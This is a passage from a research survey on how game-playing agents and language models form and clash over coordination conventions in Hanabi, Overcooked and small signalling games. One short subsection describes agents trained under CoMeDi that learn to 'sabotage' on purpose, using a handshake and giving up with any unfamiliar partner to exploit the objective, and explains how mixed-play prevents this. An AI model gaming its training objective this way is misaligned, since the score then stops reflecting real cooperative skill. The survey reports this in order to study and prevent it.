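In the paper's example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. Hanabi has two copies of each 2, 3 and 4 in every colour, and one copy of each 5. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in her partner's hand or the discard pile, and the blue stack already contains a 2 and a 3. That leaves eight cards that hers could be:

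| Copies left | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s would fit, so the probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If players made many plays like this one and only a quarter failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 25 = 37.5 percentage points. In this example, the other cards in the player's hand carry no information. When they do, the program has to consider all possible hands together.

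#### When the gap must be zero

Fukushima and colleagues proved that, over enough games, the gap approaches zero if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content that those choices produce.
3. The player acts only on the record of the game, with no outside information such as a chat message.

A partner would meet the second condition by picking one of the player's cards at random and naming its colour or its rank.

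The proof compares all the deals that fit the record so far. A fair shuffle makes them equally likely at the start. Under the second condition, the partner would have been equally likely to make the same choices in each deal, so those choices give no reason to favour one deal over another. Under the third, the player's own choices don't either. The calculated probability of failure is therefore the true one, and no strategy for picking cards can beat it on average. In a simulation of about two million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

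If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a lasting gap therefore shows that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some further way. It does not prove that the two shared a convention, because a partner who prefers to point out playable cards also breaks the second condition. In one simulation, a player that always played the hinted card had a gap of 15.5 points with such a partner. The gap also cannot show whether a convention is arbitrary, meaning that another way of hinting would have worked as well.

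A gap of zero can also mislead. An agent that plays only cards it is certain about always has a gap of zero, no matter how much its partner's hints convey.

#### Gaps for people and agents

Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap in 425 public games between people, in 2,035 games from a 2017 experiment that paired people with three hand-written agents, and in games they simulated. They also tested off-belief agents at five levels, pairing each agent with copies of itself. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

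| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with any of the three agents | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Hand-written agents with one another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
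| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

People who played together did not always pick the card that looked safest on its literal content. If they had, 15.6 per cent of their plays would have failed instead of 5.3 per cent.

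The small gap between hand-written agents is much less informative, because they were already certain of success in 82 per cent of their plays. The off-belief agents show that software can have a large gap. Judged by the literal reading, each level took greater risks than the one below it, yet from level 2 upwards only 2 or 3 per cent of plays failed.

### Reading too much into a hint

The three agents in the 2017 experiment differ in how they use hints. Intentional predicts how a person will respond and picks the hint most likely to produce the intended play or discard. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as requests to play or discard. Outer only tries to add information the person lacks.

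People took about the same literal risk with all three agents, so they seem to have relied on hints about equally with each. When a person responded to a hint by playing a card, the play failed 30.8 per cent of the time with Outer, compared with 7.6 per cent with Full and 8.3 per cent with Intentional. Of the cards that Outer pointed out, 43.5 per cent were playable, against 57 to 59 per cent for the other two. The most likely explanation is that people often took a hint to mean "play this", whatever Outer's reason for giving it.

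This comparison is stronger than the one between human and AI partners because the experiment randomly assigned an agent for each game, while the two groups of people in the table used different websites and may have differed in experience. The gap was also larger with Full and Intentional when Fukushima and colleagues compared games by the same person. Two of the 228 participants in the experiment supplied more than half of the human plays, but the overall gap only falls to 14.6 points if each participant counts equally.

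The contrast is sharpest for cards that no hint had pointed to. When people played these cards with human partners, 22.3 per cent of the plays failed, compared with a literal prediction of 68.5 per cent. With AI partners, 84.3 per cent failed, compared with a prediction of 72.2 per cent. When a partner tends to point out playable cards, the remaining cards are more likely to fail than the literal prediction suggests.

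Off-belief agents can have similar trouble when their levels differ. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, paired a level-5 agent with a level-1 agent. A level-5 agent often plays a card as soon as its partner names the card's colour. Less than 1 per cent of these plays failed when its partner was a copy of itself, but 13.3 per cent failed when its partner was level 1. The mixed pair averaged 19.33 points, lower than the 21.09 that two level-1 agents scored together. Agents from levels 2 to 5 worked well with one another, probably because each level keeps most of the conventions of the level below and adds to them.

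A designer therefore cannot make an agent safe with every partner just by making it read more or less into hints. The level 1 agent misses what the human clone's hints imply, while the level 5 agent infers things that the level 1 agent's hints don't imply.

### Where people and off-belief agents agree

Fukushima and Puphal sorted the plays by situation to find the source of the gaps. For level 5, three quarters of the total gap came from cards played immediately after a colour hint. A colour hint gives no rank, so 41.1 per cent of these plays should have failed if the hint carried only its literal meaning, but only 0.8 per cent did. That gap of 40.3 points was almost the same as the 40.9 points for people. Both groups evidently treat a fresh colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. In the situations where people and agents behave alike, people were no closer to level 5 than to level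 2.

The main difference is that some hints point to one card but lead the player to play another. Players call one family of these signals the finesse. Suppose no stack has got past 1, and Ann points out a 3 in Ben's hand, which he cannot play yet. Under a finesse convention, Ben would infer that Ann also sees the missing 2 in his hand, and he would play the card in an agreed position, even though no hint has pointed to it.

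The human games contain 193 plays in which someone responded to a colour hint by playing a different card that no hint had touched. By the literal reading, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did. Level 5 rarely made such plays, and when it did, its expected and actual failure rates differed by only 6.1 percentage points. The human pattern recurred in the 1,858 human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, which come from the same website.

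Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce such signals. A player at each level interprets a hint as if a player one level down had given it. If players at the lower level never use a hint about one card to refer to another, players at the next level have no reason to read hints that way. More levels would then refine the existing conventions without adding this one.

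### Blocking one convention at a time

To measure how much a pair depends on a particular convention, which a large gap does not show, Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from making certain plays. Whenever an agent was about to make one, the program blocked it and the agent took its next-best action.

When neither agent could play a card immediately after receiving a colour hint about it, their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. But the hint kept its meaning, and the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they could not play any card they knew only from colour hints, the score fell by 5.77 points.

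The researchers then divided the plays into narrower kinds and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking only the largest kind lowered the score by 0.39 points, but blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27. The losses from blocking each of the eight separately added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84.

Private codes are hard to remove one by one, partly because an agent that loses one way of acting on a signal can often use another. The agents in the blocking experiment did not train again afterwards, and might have recovered more of their score if they had.

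### What a clone of human play leaves out

Human proxies are useful in tests only if they keep the conventions that matter. Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 human games and, for comparison, another on games played by a level-5 agent. Neither clone played coherently with a copy of itself, so they tested both with a level-5 partner.

The human clone had learned to play a card straight after a colour hint, with a gap of 59.9 points in the most common version of this situation. When a colour hint had touched a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. When it played its newest card and no hint had touched that card, 95.5 per cent of the plays failed. It had learned that people sometimes make this play, but not when they make it. The clone of level 5 reproduced most of level 5's habits, so a general lack of data does not explain why the human clone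 missed these conventions. The missing conventions were rare in the training games, and imitation of level 5 improved as the number of games grew.

The choice of partner makes the result less clear, though, because Level 5 hardly uses indirect hints. Even a perfect imitation of a human player might have misread it. A clone trained on far more games, or improved by self-play as the proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues were, might also do better. Until someone tests those proxies in the same way, a high score with them is weak evidence that an agent can handle the rarer human signals.

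### Conventions that players teach one another

The human games in both studies come from hanab.live, a website whose players publish and teach a detailed system of conventions. The system covers which of several touched cards a hint refers to, which card to discard next, and the finesse. The human gap of 26.2 points was therefore measured among people who had largely studied the same rules, and casual players would probably have a smaller one. Even pairs with only one recorded game together, whose members each appeared in at most two games, had a gap of 22.1 points. They could coordinate as strangers because they had learned the system beforehand.

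The gap also doesn't measure skill. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points with its own copy, compared with 18.52 in the human games, but people had the larger gap. In the 2017 experiment, Full had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays, and 15.4 per cent of those plays failed. Intentional waited until it was certain, so it had a gap of zero and almost never failed.

A shared system of conventions can put an agent at a disadvantage with the people who know the game best. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two Hanabi agents trained with human data, without telling players which of their partners were agents. The experts had each played for more than 500 hours. The agents generally did better with non-experts, while experts did clearly better with one another, though there were few games in each group. The training games came from Board Game Arena, where fewer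 of these experts play, so the agents may have learned the conventions of a different population.

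## Training for many conventions and adapting to the one in use

An agent that has learned one population's conventions can still work with people from another if it can tell, during play, which convention its partner follows. To do this, it must already know several conventions and recognise the signs of each.

### Inferring a partner's convention

Suppose an agent in the dinner game meets the same partner every evening. It starts out thinking that she is equally likely to follow the Luigi's or the Fabio's convention. It also assumes that she follows her convention 90 per cent of the time and otherwise goes to the other restaurant. If she goes to Luigi's on the first evening, the probability that she follows the Luigi's convention becomes

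(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If she goes there again, it rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. If she goes to the other restaurant instead, it returns to one half.

On the first evening the agent can only guess, so it has a 50 per cent chance of meeting her. On the second evening it goes where she went on the first, which raises the chance to 82 per cent. An agent that knew her convention from the start would have a 90 per cent chance each evening. Not knowing the convention therefore lowers the agent's chance of meeting her by 40 percentage points on the first evening and by 8 on the second.

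Adapting to a partner's convention helps little if the first mistake is fatal. A driver who wrongly guesses who will give way in a single-lane tunnel may not get a second attempt, and waiting to see what the other car does can look like giving way.

Large losses can also make a known convention useless. In Lewis's variant of the meeting problem, an agent should go to the first place only if the probability that its partner will be there is above 0.9. After the partner has gone there twice, the probability that she will go again is about 0.89, and further visits bring it closer to 0.9 but never above it. The agent should keep going to the second place however sure it is of the convention, because the partner still departs from her convention one time in ten.

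The partner's convention may also be missing from the agent's list. Suppose she alternates between Luigi's and Fabio's, starting with Luigi's. On the second evening the agent goes to Luigi's, but she goes to Fabio's. Having seen one visit to each, the agent guesses on the third evening. She goes to Luigi's that evening, so the agent goes there on the fourth and misses her again. It meets her one evening in four on average, but would meet her half the time by tossing a coin. The agent would do better if it also allowed for a partner who fits neither convention. After four evenings, her visits are nearly eight times as probable if she chose by tossing a coin as under either listed convention.

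Trained agents can fail in a less orderly way when a partner does something new. Gessler and colleagues tested the agents from the 2019 Overcooked study in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When people left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down.

### Fictitious Co-Play

A kitchen allows too many conventions for a designer to write them all down. Strouse, McKee and colleagues therefore used self-play to produce them, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

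1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed, and save copies of each agent as it learns. These copies are called checkpoints.
2. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the saved copies, which no longer learn.

The partners vary in convention because they were trained from different seeds, and in skill because they were saved at different points in training. For each of the 32 agents, the researchers kept the untrained network, a copy that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent, which makes 96 partners. These partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them. Its network has a memory, so it can change how it plays during a game. Training all the agents together would work less well, because agents that learn together tend to end up playing the same way.

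In a study with 114 people, each participant played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens. People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, trained in a population that learned together, or trained with an imitation model of people (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred it to all three, though the last preference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Like the participants, the agent used both pots about equally when a kitchen had two. The other agents strongly favored one pot, as Carroll and colleagues had seen in their self-play agents.

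Knowing several conventions may account for only part of this success. Strouse and colleagues also trained a version with the 32 finished agents alone and compared average deliveries in longer games with other programs:

| Partner | Trained with all checkpoints | Trained with finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 |

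The fully trained agents already have whatever conventions the seeds produced, so the large drop comes from leaving out the less skilled partners. People in the study also spent much of each game standing still, which skilled self-play partners rarely do, so the agent probably learned mostly how to work with slow or idle partners. The score with the human proxy rose from 8.4 with four seeds to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off as more seeds were added.

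#### Half-trained agents and human beginners

In *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024) compared checkpoints with people and concluded that checkpoints do not represent human levels of skill. Self-play agents learn in a different pattern from people, and a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a person of low skill. This undermines the usual explanation for why checkpoints help, but does not show that they don't help. An agent can benefit from practice with an untrained network even though no human beginner moves at random.

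Some researchers have changed which checkpoints they use. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) assumes that people have at least basic skill, and uses checkpoints that earn 35, 70 and 100 per cent of the best reward. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still uses checkpoints to represent skill, both in its training partners and in its separate test partners. Testing an agent with checkpoints as partners cannot show whether it copes with human beginners.

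### Searching for conventions that clash

Separate training runs may find the same convention. Rewarding agents for choosing different actions can add variety, but the differences may be trivial. For example, two cooks who take different routes to the same pot can still work together perfectly. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, looked instead for conventions that fail when each partner follows a different one.

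Their method, CoMeDi, finds conventions one at a time, starting with ordinary self-play. For each new convention π, it picks out π\*, the earlier convention that works best with π, and maximises

J(π, π) − α J(π, π\*) + β J_M(π, π\*).

The first term is the self-play score. The second subtracts the cross-play score, so a new convention gains little if it works well with an old one. The third, mixed-play, prevents a kind of cheating described below. α and β weight the last two terms.

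The researchers show the effect of the penalty in a small game. Two players each take three steps left or right without seeing each other's moves. They earn one reward if the first player begins with left and the second ends with left, which players moving at random do a quarter of the time. They earn a different reward only through one exact sequence of moves, which random players make one time in 64. When the researchers rewarded agents for varied actions, both agents usually learned to earn the first reward. Setting the cross-play penalty to α = 1 cancelled the first reward for the second agent, which consistently learned the rare sequence instead.

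#### Sabotage and how mixed-play prevents it

The penalty also rewards agents for failing on purpose. Suppose a cook begins each game by leaving a plate in an odd place. A copy of itself picks the plate up, and the two then cook as usual. Any other partner ignores the plate, so the cook does nothing for the rest of the game. The method rewards this agent because it scores well in self-play and badly in cross-play, but it may cook exactly as the earlier agents do. Sarkar and colleagues call its opening signal a handshake.

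In mixed-play, the program chooses a random moment in each game. Until then, it takes each player's moves at random from either the new or the old convention. After that, both players follow the new convention, and only this part counts towards J_M. A partner may now cooperate for the rest of the game even after a plate has been left untouched, so an agent that gives up when it sees such a plate loses points.

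Sarkar and colleagues tested this with two players on a line of five places. Both must move at every step, they score by landing on the same place, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large loss. A player stepped off in 16 per cent of cross-play games without mixed-play, and in none with any of the three mixed-play weights tested. The middle weight, 0.5, also gave a perfect self-play score. At a weight of 1, the new agent followed the same course as the first convention in 24 per cent of cross-play games, so too much mixed-play works against the search for variety.

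#### Twenty-five people on the ring

Sarkar and colleagues used the method to find eight conventions for Overcooked, then trained one final agent by self-play while also having it imitate all eight. They tested it with 25 people in 40-second games. In Coordination Ring, people averaged 3.68 points with this agent, 2.48 with one trained on eight conventions found without mixed-play, 2.24 with one that had learned from a population rewarded for varied actions, and 2.08 with an ordinary self-play agent. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, slightly but significantly less than with the final agent (p = 0.045).

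Of the 5,000 situations the agent met in these games, 2,349 pointed to one of the eight conventions with a probability above one half. Half of those pointed to the first convention, which ordinary self-play had produced. Twenty players followed the first convention most often, three the eighth and two the third, but nobody kept to a single convention throughout.

An agent trained only by self-play scored lowest even though most people leaned towards a self-play convention, so being able to respond when people departed from that convention seems to have mattered. All these situations come from games with the same agent, so people may also have been following its lead.

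### Generated partners and unfamiliar kitchens

Mixed-play can exclude conventions that people use. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, built a version of Counter Circuit in which cooks can make either onion soup or tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a pot. An onion cook and a tomato cook who play together can reach a point in the game from which they cannot recover. CoMeDi therefore tends not to keep both cooks in its collection, and the agents it trained never learned to use tomatoes.

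Liang and colleagues proposed generating new partners to fill the gaps between known ones. They trained a generative model on records of play by people or simulated agents. The model represents each partner's style as a short list of numbers, and changing the numbers produces new partners. The final agent practises with a new generated partner in each game. With a few dozen human games, the designer can also choose numbers close to those that describe people.

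Eighty people played one-minute games with the resulting agents. The MEP method in the table trains a population with a bonus for variety.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Onions and tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Imitation model of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from the MEP population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
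| Generated from MEP and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

With tomatoes available, the agent trained with an imitation model beat all three agents trained directly with simulated populations. Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite for Fictitious Co-Play in simpler kitchens. Simulated partners may leave out more of what people do when there are more ways to play. The two highest scores in the last column are not clearly better than the imitation model's, since even the top method's lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

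Using only eight seeds in this study may have weakened Fictitious Co-Play. But in Strouse and colleagues' own tests, cutting the seeds from 32 to eight lowered the score with a human proxy only from 10.6 to 9.1 deliveries.

All these agents played in the same kitchens they had trained in. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also varied the kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method first trains a population by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, then trains a final agent with frozen members of that population in more such kitchens. The final agent must also predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner will do. Without this extra task, the agent scored clearly lower with agents from other runs.

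In a simpler task, two agents had to stop at the same goal out of two. When both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, an agent trained by self-play in many environments earned about half as much reward as one trained by the full method. Training in varied environments had not kept the self-play agents from forming private conventions.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Their agent scored significantly higher than those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, MEP and two other methods, and participants rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained in either kitchen, while all but one of the other agents had trained in both.

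*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports good results for 40 people playing with an agent that had trained with varied, suboptimal partners. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between agents, which the paper attributes to differences in participants' experience with the game.

### Separating the task from the partner

A basketball player who changes teams has to learn new hand signals but not how to dribble. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) built a network that similarly separates knowledge of a partner's conventions from knowledge of the task.

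In one example, two players each choose one of four levers and score if they choose the same lever and it is worth points. In situation A, only lever 1 is worth points. In situation B, levers 2 and 4 are worth the same number of points, and the others are worth none. Any competent partner will choose lever 1 in A, but the choice between levers 2 and 4 in B is a convention. An agent that meets a new partner should therefore have to learn only which lever that partner chooses in B.

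The network has one task module, which it uses with everyone, and a separate module for each partner. The task module gives every action a in situation s a probability g(a | s), and partner i's module gives it a probability hᵢ(a | z), where z is a summary of the situation supplied by the task module. The agent chooses actions in proportion to the product:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z).

Many pairs of modules would give the same product, so training also penalises the task module for differing from the agent's average behaviour across its n partners:

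Σₐ | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s) |.

If half the training partners choose lever 2 in B and half choose lever 4, the task module learns to give levers 2 and 4 a probability of one half each. In A, it learns to choose lever 1 every time.

With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module. If the fresh module treats all four levers alike, the agent gets A right at once. In B it matches the partner half the time, compared with a quarter if it chose among all four levers. It then only has to learn which of two levers she prefers. If instead the payoffs in A change and the partner stays the same, the agent can keep the partner module and continue to use their convention in B.

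Shih and colleagues report quick adaptation to new partners in this game, in a block-placing task and in a small version of Hanabi. This is not zero-shot coordination, because the agent must be told which partner it is playing with and needs further training with each new one. Their model also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation is independent of her choices in others. But many human conventions apply across situations. For example, a driver who keeps left on a straight road will also keep left on a bend.

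An agent could avoid the extra training by estimating a partner's style during the game and using the estimate directly. Liang and colleagues tried this with estimates from their generative model. The agent learned faster at first but got worse as training went on, because it came to rely too heavily on those estimates.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Methods are hard to compare across studies that recruit different people and use different Overcooked kitchens. Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge for Hanabi, in which every agent plays with the same human proxies.

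Two proxies play two-player games and two play three-player games, for which the researchers had 46,525 human games. Each proxy began as an imitation model, but imitation alone produced fragile players. When paired with their own copies, the two-player models lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11 and 18 per cent of games, and the three-player models in 76 and 66 per cent. Anchored self-play then reduced zero scores to below half a per cent.

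They checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people:

- They paired the proxies with the original imitation models. Most of these games went well, though some failed completely.
- They had the proxies predict moves in human games kept out of training. The two-player proxies chose the human move 63 per cent of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the imitation models.
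- They compared playing habits. When a hint was possible, people in two-player games gave one 47 per cent of the time and the proxies 45 and 48 per cent. People and proxies also knew about equally much about the cards they played.

Averages like these could match even if the proxies had lost rare conventions, which happened to a clone of human play in the work on finesses. Dizdarević and colleagues call testing the proxies with live players the ultimate check, but they have not yet done it.

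Entrants may train on the released games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The organisers keep the proxies on their server so that nobody can train against them. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. In an optional second test, the agent predicts human moves.

The first results, in average points out of 25, were as follows.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
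|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitation model | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Anchored self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Imitation | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning leads the two-player test, although it doesn't train for any particular range of partners. Fictitious Co-Play, which used four checkpoints from each of 36 seeds, finished seven points behind. Hanabi players can invent far more codes than 36 training runs will find, so the human convention was probably missing from Fictitious Co-Play's training population. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest three-player average, but it played only 100 games and its lead over anchored self-play is small.

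The second-place method, which Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked, is limited by a shortage of data. When the researchers built its imitation model from the full set of human games, the agent averaged 22.59 points in two-player games, close to the 22.76 the proxies score when playing with each other.

Predicting people's moves and playing well with them were different skills in the two-player test. The imitation model predicted human moves better than any other entrant but was the worst partner. The agent trained to respond to an imitation model was a good partner but predicted human moves very badly.

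### When both partners adapt

The proxies can respond to what has happened in a game, but unlike people, they do not learn from one game to the next. When two partners adjust to each other at the same time, their adjustments can conflict.

Suppose two agents in the dinner game both use the inference from the start of this section, and each goes where it expects the other to be. On the first evening, A goes to Luigi's and B goes to Fabio's. Each then expects the other to return to the restaurant it chose, so they swap restaurants and miss each other again. Each now knows that the other has gone to each restaurant once, so it has to guess. If they choose the same restaurant, they meet and keep meeting there, because both now have more evidence for that restaurant. If not, they swap again the next evening.

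These two agents take three evenings on average to meet, compared with two for players who toss coins and one and a half for an agent whose partner always goes to the same place. The inference fails here because each agent assumes its partner has a fixed convention when the partner is also adapting.

How quickly an agent should adapt therefore depends on its partner. If the agent switches restaurants after a miss with probability a, and its partner does so with probability b, they meet the next evening only if exactly one of them switches. The probability of this is

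a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

The agent does best to switch every time if b, the partner's probability of switching, is below one half, and to stay put if b is above one half. Fictitious Co-Play trains agents only with frozen partners, so it favours agents that adapt to their partner. Such agents suit a person who keeps to her own habits, but they could fail to coordinate with one who switches just as readily.

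Participants' remarks in Strouse and colleagues' study suggest that people can take advantage of a partner that behaves consistently. One participant wrote that an agent seemed to choose a role and stick with it, which left the other role free, and that this seemed the most efficient way to work. Another complained that some agents were "chaotic" and wrote, "I could not find a way to adapt to them."

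People also change which tasks they do when they work with an agent. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, compared human pairs in Overcooked with people playing alongside an agent. The human pairs improved over successive games as they worked out shared strategies. People playing with the agent tended to take over delivering the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, but their scores stayed about the same, so the scores alone would not have shown this change.

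Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose over the course of their study and concluded that participants were learning and adapting. But about half the participants described themselves as new to Overcooked, and each played with a series of different agents, so much of the improvement may have come from learning the game. A single one-minute game also leaves little time to learn a partner's habits. *CooT* (2025) gave people more time by having 36 participants play eight games with each agent. An experimenter could then test whether people had learned an agent's convention by switching some of them to an equally skilled agent with a different convention and checking whether their scores fell.

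## Language-model agents and the conventions they take to be natural

Most of the agents described so far learned their habits while training on the task itself. They received a kitchen or a hand of cards as numbers, which contained no information about people's preference for heads over tails. A large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing before it receives a task, which is described to it in words. It may therefore share the associations that make an option stand out to people, which Other-Play discards and ordinary self-play never learns.

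Such associations could let a model coordinate with a stranger on the first attempt. But a model can also treat its own reading of a signal as the obvious one when its partner has settled on another, and it may be just as confident as when their readings match.

### Cat and Dog

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Cat and Dog, their name for the pet game that Hu and colleagues used to explain off-belief learning. As before, Bob's guess gains or loses 10 points, and Alice can signal with the light without losing points or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

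Showing Bob the animal therefore earns 5 points. Suppose instead that Alice uses the light, that Bob always guesses from it, and that he reads it as she meant it with probability p. Signalling then earns

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75.

Bob's threshold is lower, because by his turn it is too late to remove the wall. He should guess rather than end the game for 0.5 points whenever p is above 0.525. If he is 60 per cent sure of the code, he is right to guess, even though Alice should not have relied on the light.

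The researchers told the models that they would play with independently built partners and should aim for a high score with them. Many models signalled anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and used "light on" to mean a cat. It wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured either code, but then relied on the idea that acting usually goes with the first option and not acting with the second. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light as an active warning, called "light on" for a dog the natural convention, and guessed dog. Its reasoning did not mention ending the game.

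Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same situation 100 times. Grok, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three quarters of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the safe choice in both roles. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they ended the game if they saw only the light.

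A model with a stable idea of the natural code could at least use that code with a copy of itself. Gemini 3 Pro did this because it used the same code in both roles. Other models did worse when the researchers told them that their partner was an identical copy. When told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned the light on for either animal.

### Programs written for nine games

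The study used nine small games, each built around one difficulty. Some models chose each action when their turn came, while others read the rules once and wrote a program with one part for each player. The two parts of a program come from the same run, so they usually work well together, as self-play partners do. For cross-play, the researchers paired one player's part from one program with the other player's part from another.

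The table gives average scores for programs by five models: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Game | What the partners face | Same program | Same model, separate runs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | An arbitrary signal or a costly safe option | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-hoc conventions | Ten rounds of a similar game, in which a signal can gain a meaning | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
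| Ad-hoc conventions, scrambled | The same, but Alice cannot see which signal Bob receives | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | A single best code | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Two equally good codes and a safe option | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Brittle bridge | A bridge that collapses if both stay on it | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
| Narrow tunnel | A passage with room for one | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
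| Matrix game | A grid of payoffs with several prominent cells | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Permuted levers | Ten rounds with five levers that each player sees under different numbers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

When programs from different models played Cat and Dog together, they scored less than Alice could have earned by ending the game. Many relied on alphabetical order but applied it differently. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" comes before "on", but some programs paired "cat" with "light on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "light off".

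In the narrow tunnel, two agents have to swap ends, and they lose a point each turn. A program can fix in advance which player waits. If player 1's program makes player 1 wait and player 2's program makes player 2 wait, neither moves. Claude Opus 4.5's programs got through in five turns when one program controlled both players, but two of the three pairings of programs from separate runs failed. Models that chose each move during play rarely had this problem with their own copies. Grok 4.1 Fast never failed in 50 games, and GPT-5.2 failed in one.

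Not all of the gaps are evidence of clashing conventions. On the brittle bridge, several programs did badly even when paired with their own other half, so the models had not solved the task. The middle column is also based on only three pairings per model.

### When the words help and when they mislead

The two versions of Tiny Hanabi show how much coordination depends on the names of the options. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which one by choosing action A or action C. In the fixed version, both ways of matching actions to cards can earn 10 points, while a safe third action earns 8. The payoffs don't favor either matching, so an agent that ignores labels should take the safe action. The language models almost all used A for card 1 and C for card 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.5 points.

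In the original version, only the reverse code always earns 10. Some programs used it, but others kept to the alphabetical code, a shared association that had become a second candidate for the convention. As a result, the average score between models fell to 6.5.

Hayler and colleagues set up the same conflict with levers, one of which paid slightly more than the others while a big red arrow marked a different one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs, and only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest-paying one. The study had no human participants, but people might well choose the marked lever too, in which case the models that followed the payoffs would fail to coordinate with them.

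Small changes in wording also changed the models' choices in Cat and Dog, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while the two small models that had played safely did so less often. In German, Qwen3-14B was more inclined to end the game as Alice. German also reverses the alphabetical order of the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Two agents that both follow alphabetical order could therefore miscoordinate if they read the same task in different languages.

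### Newer models and longer reasoning

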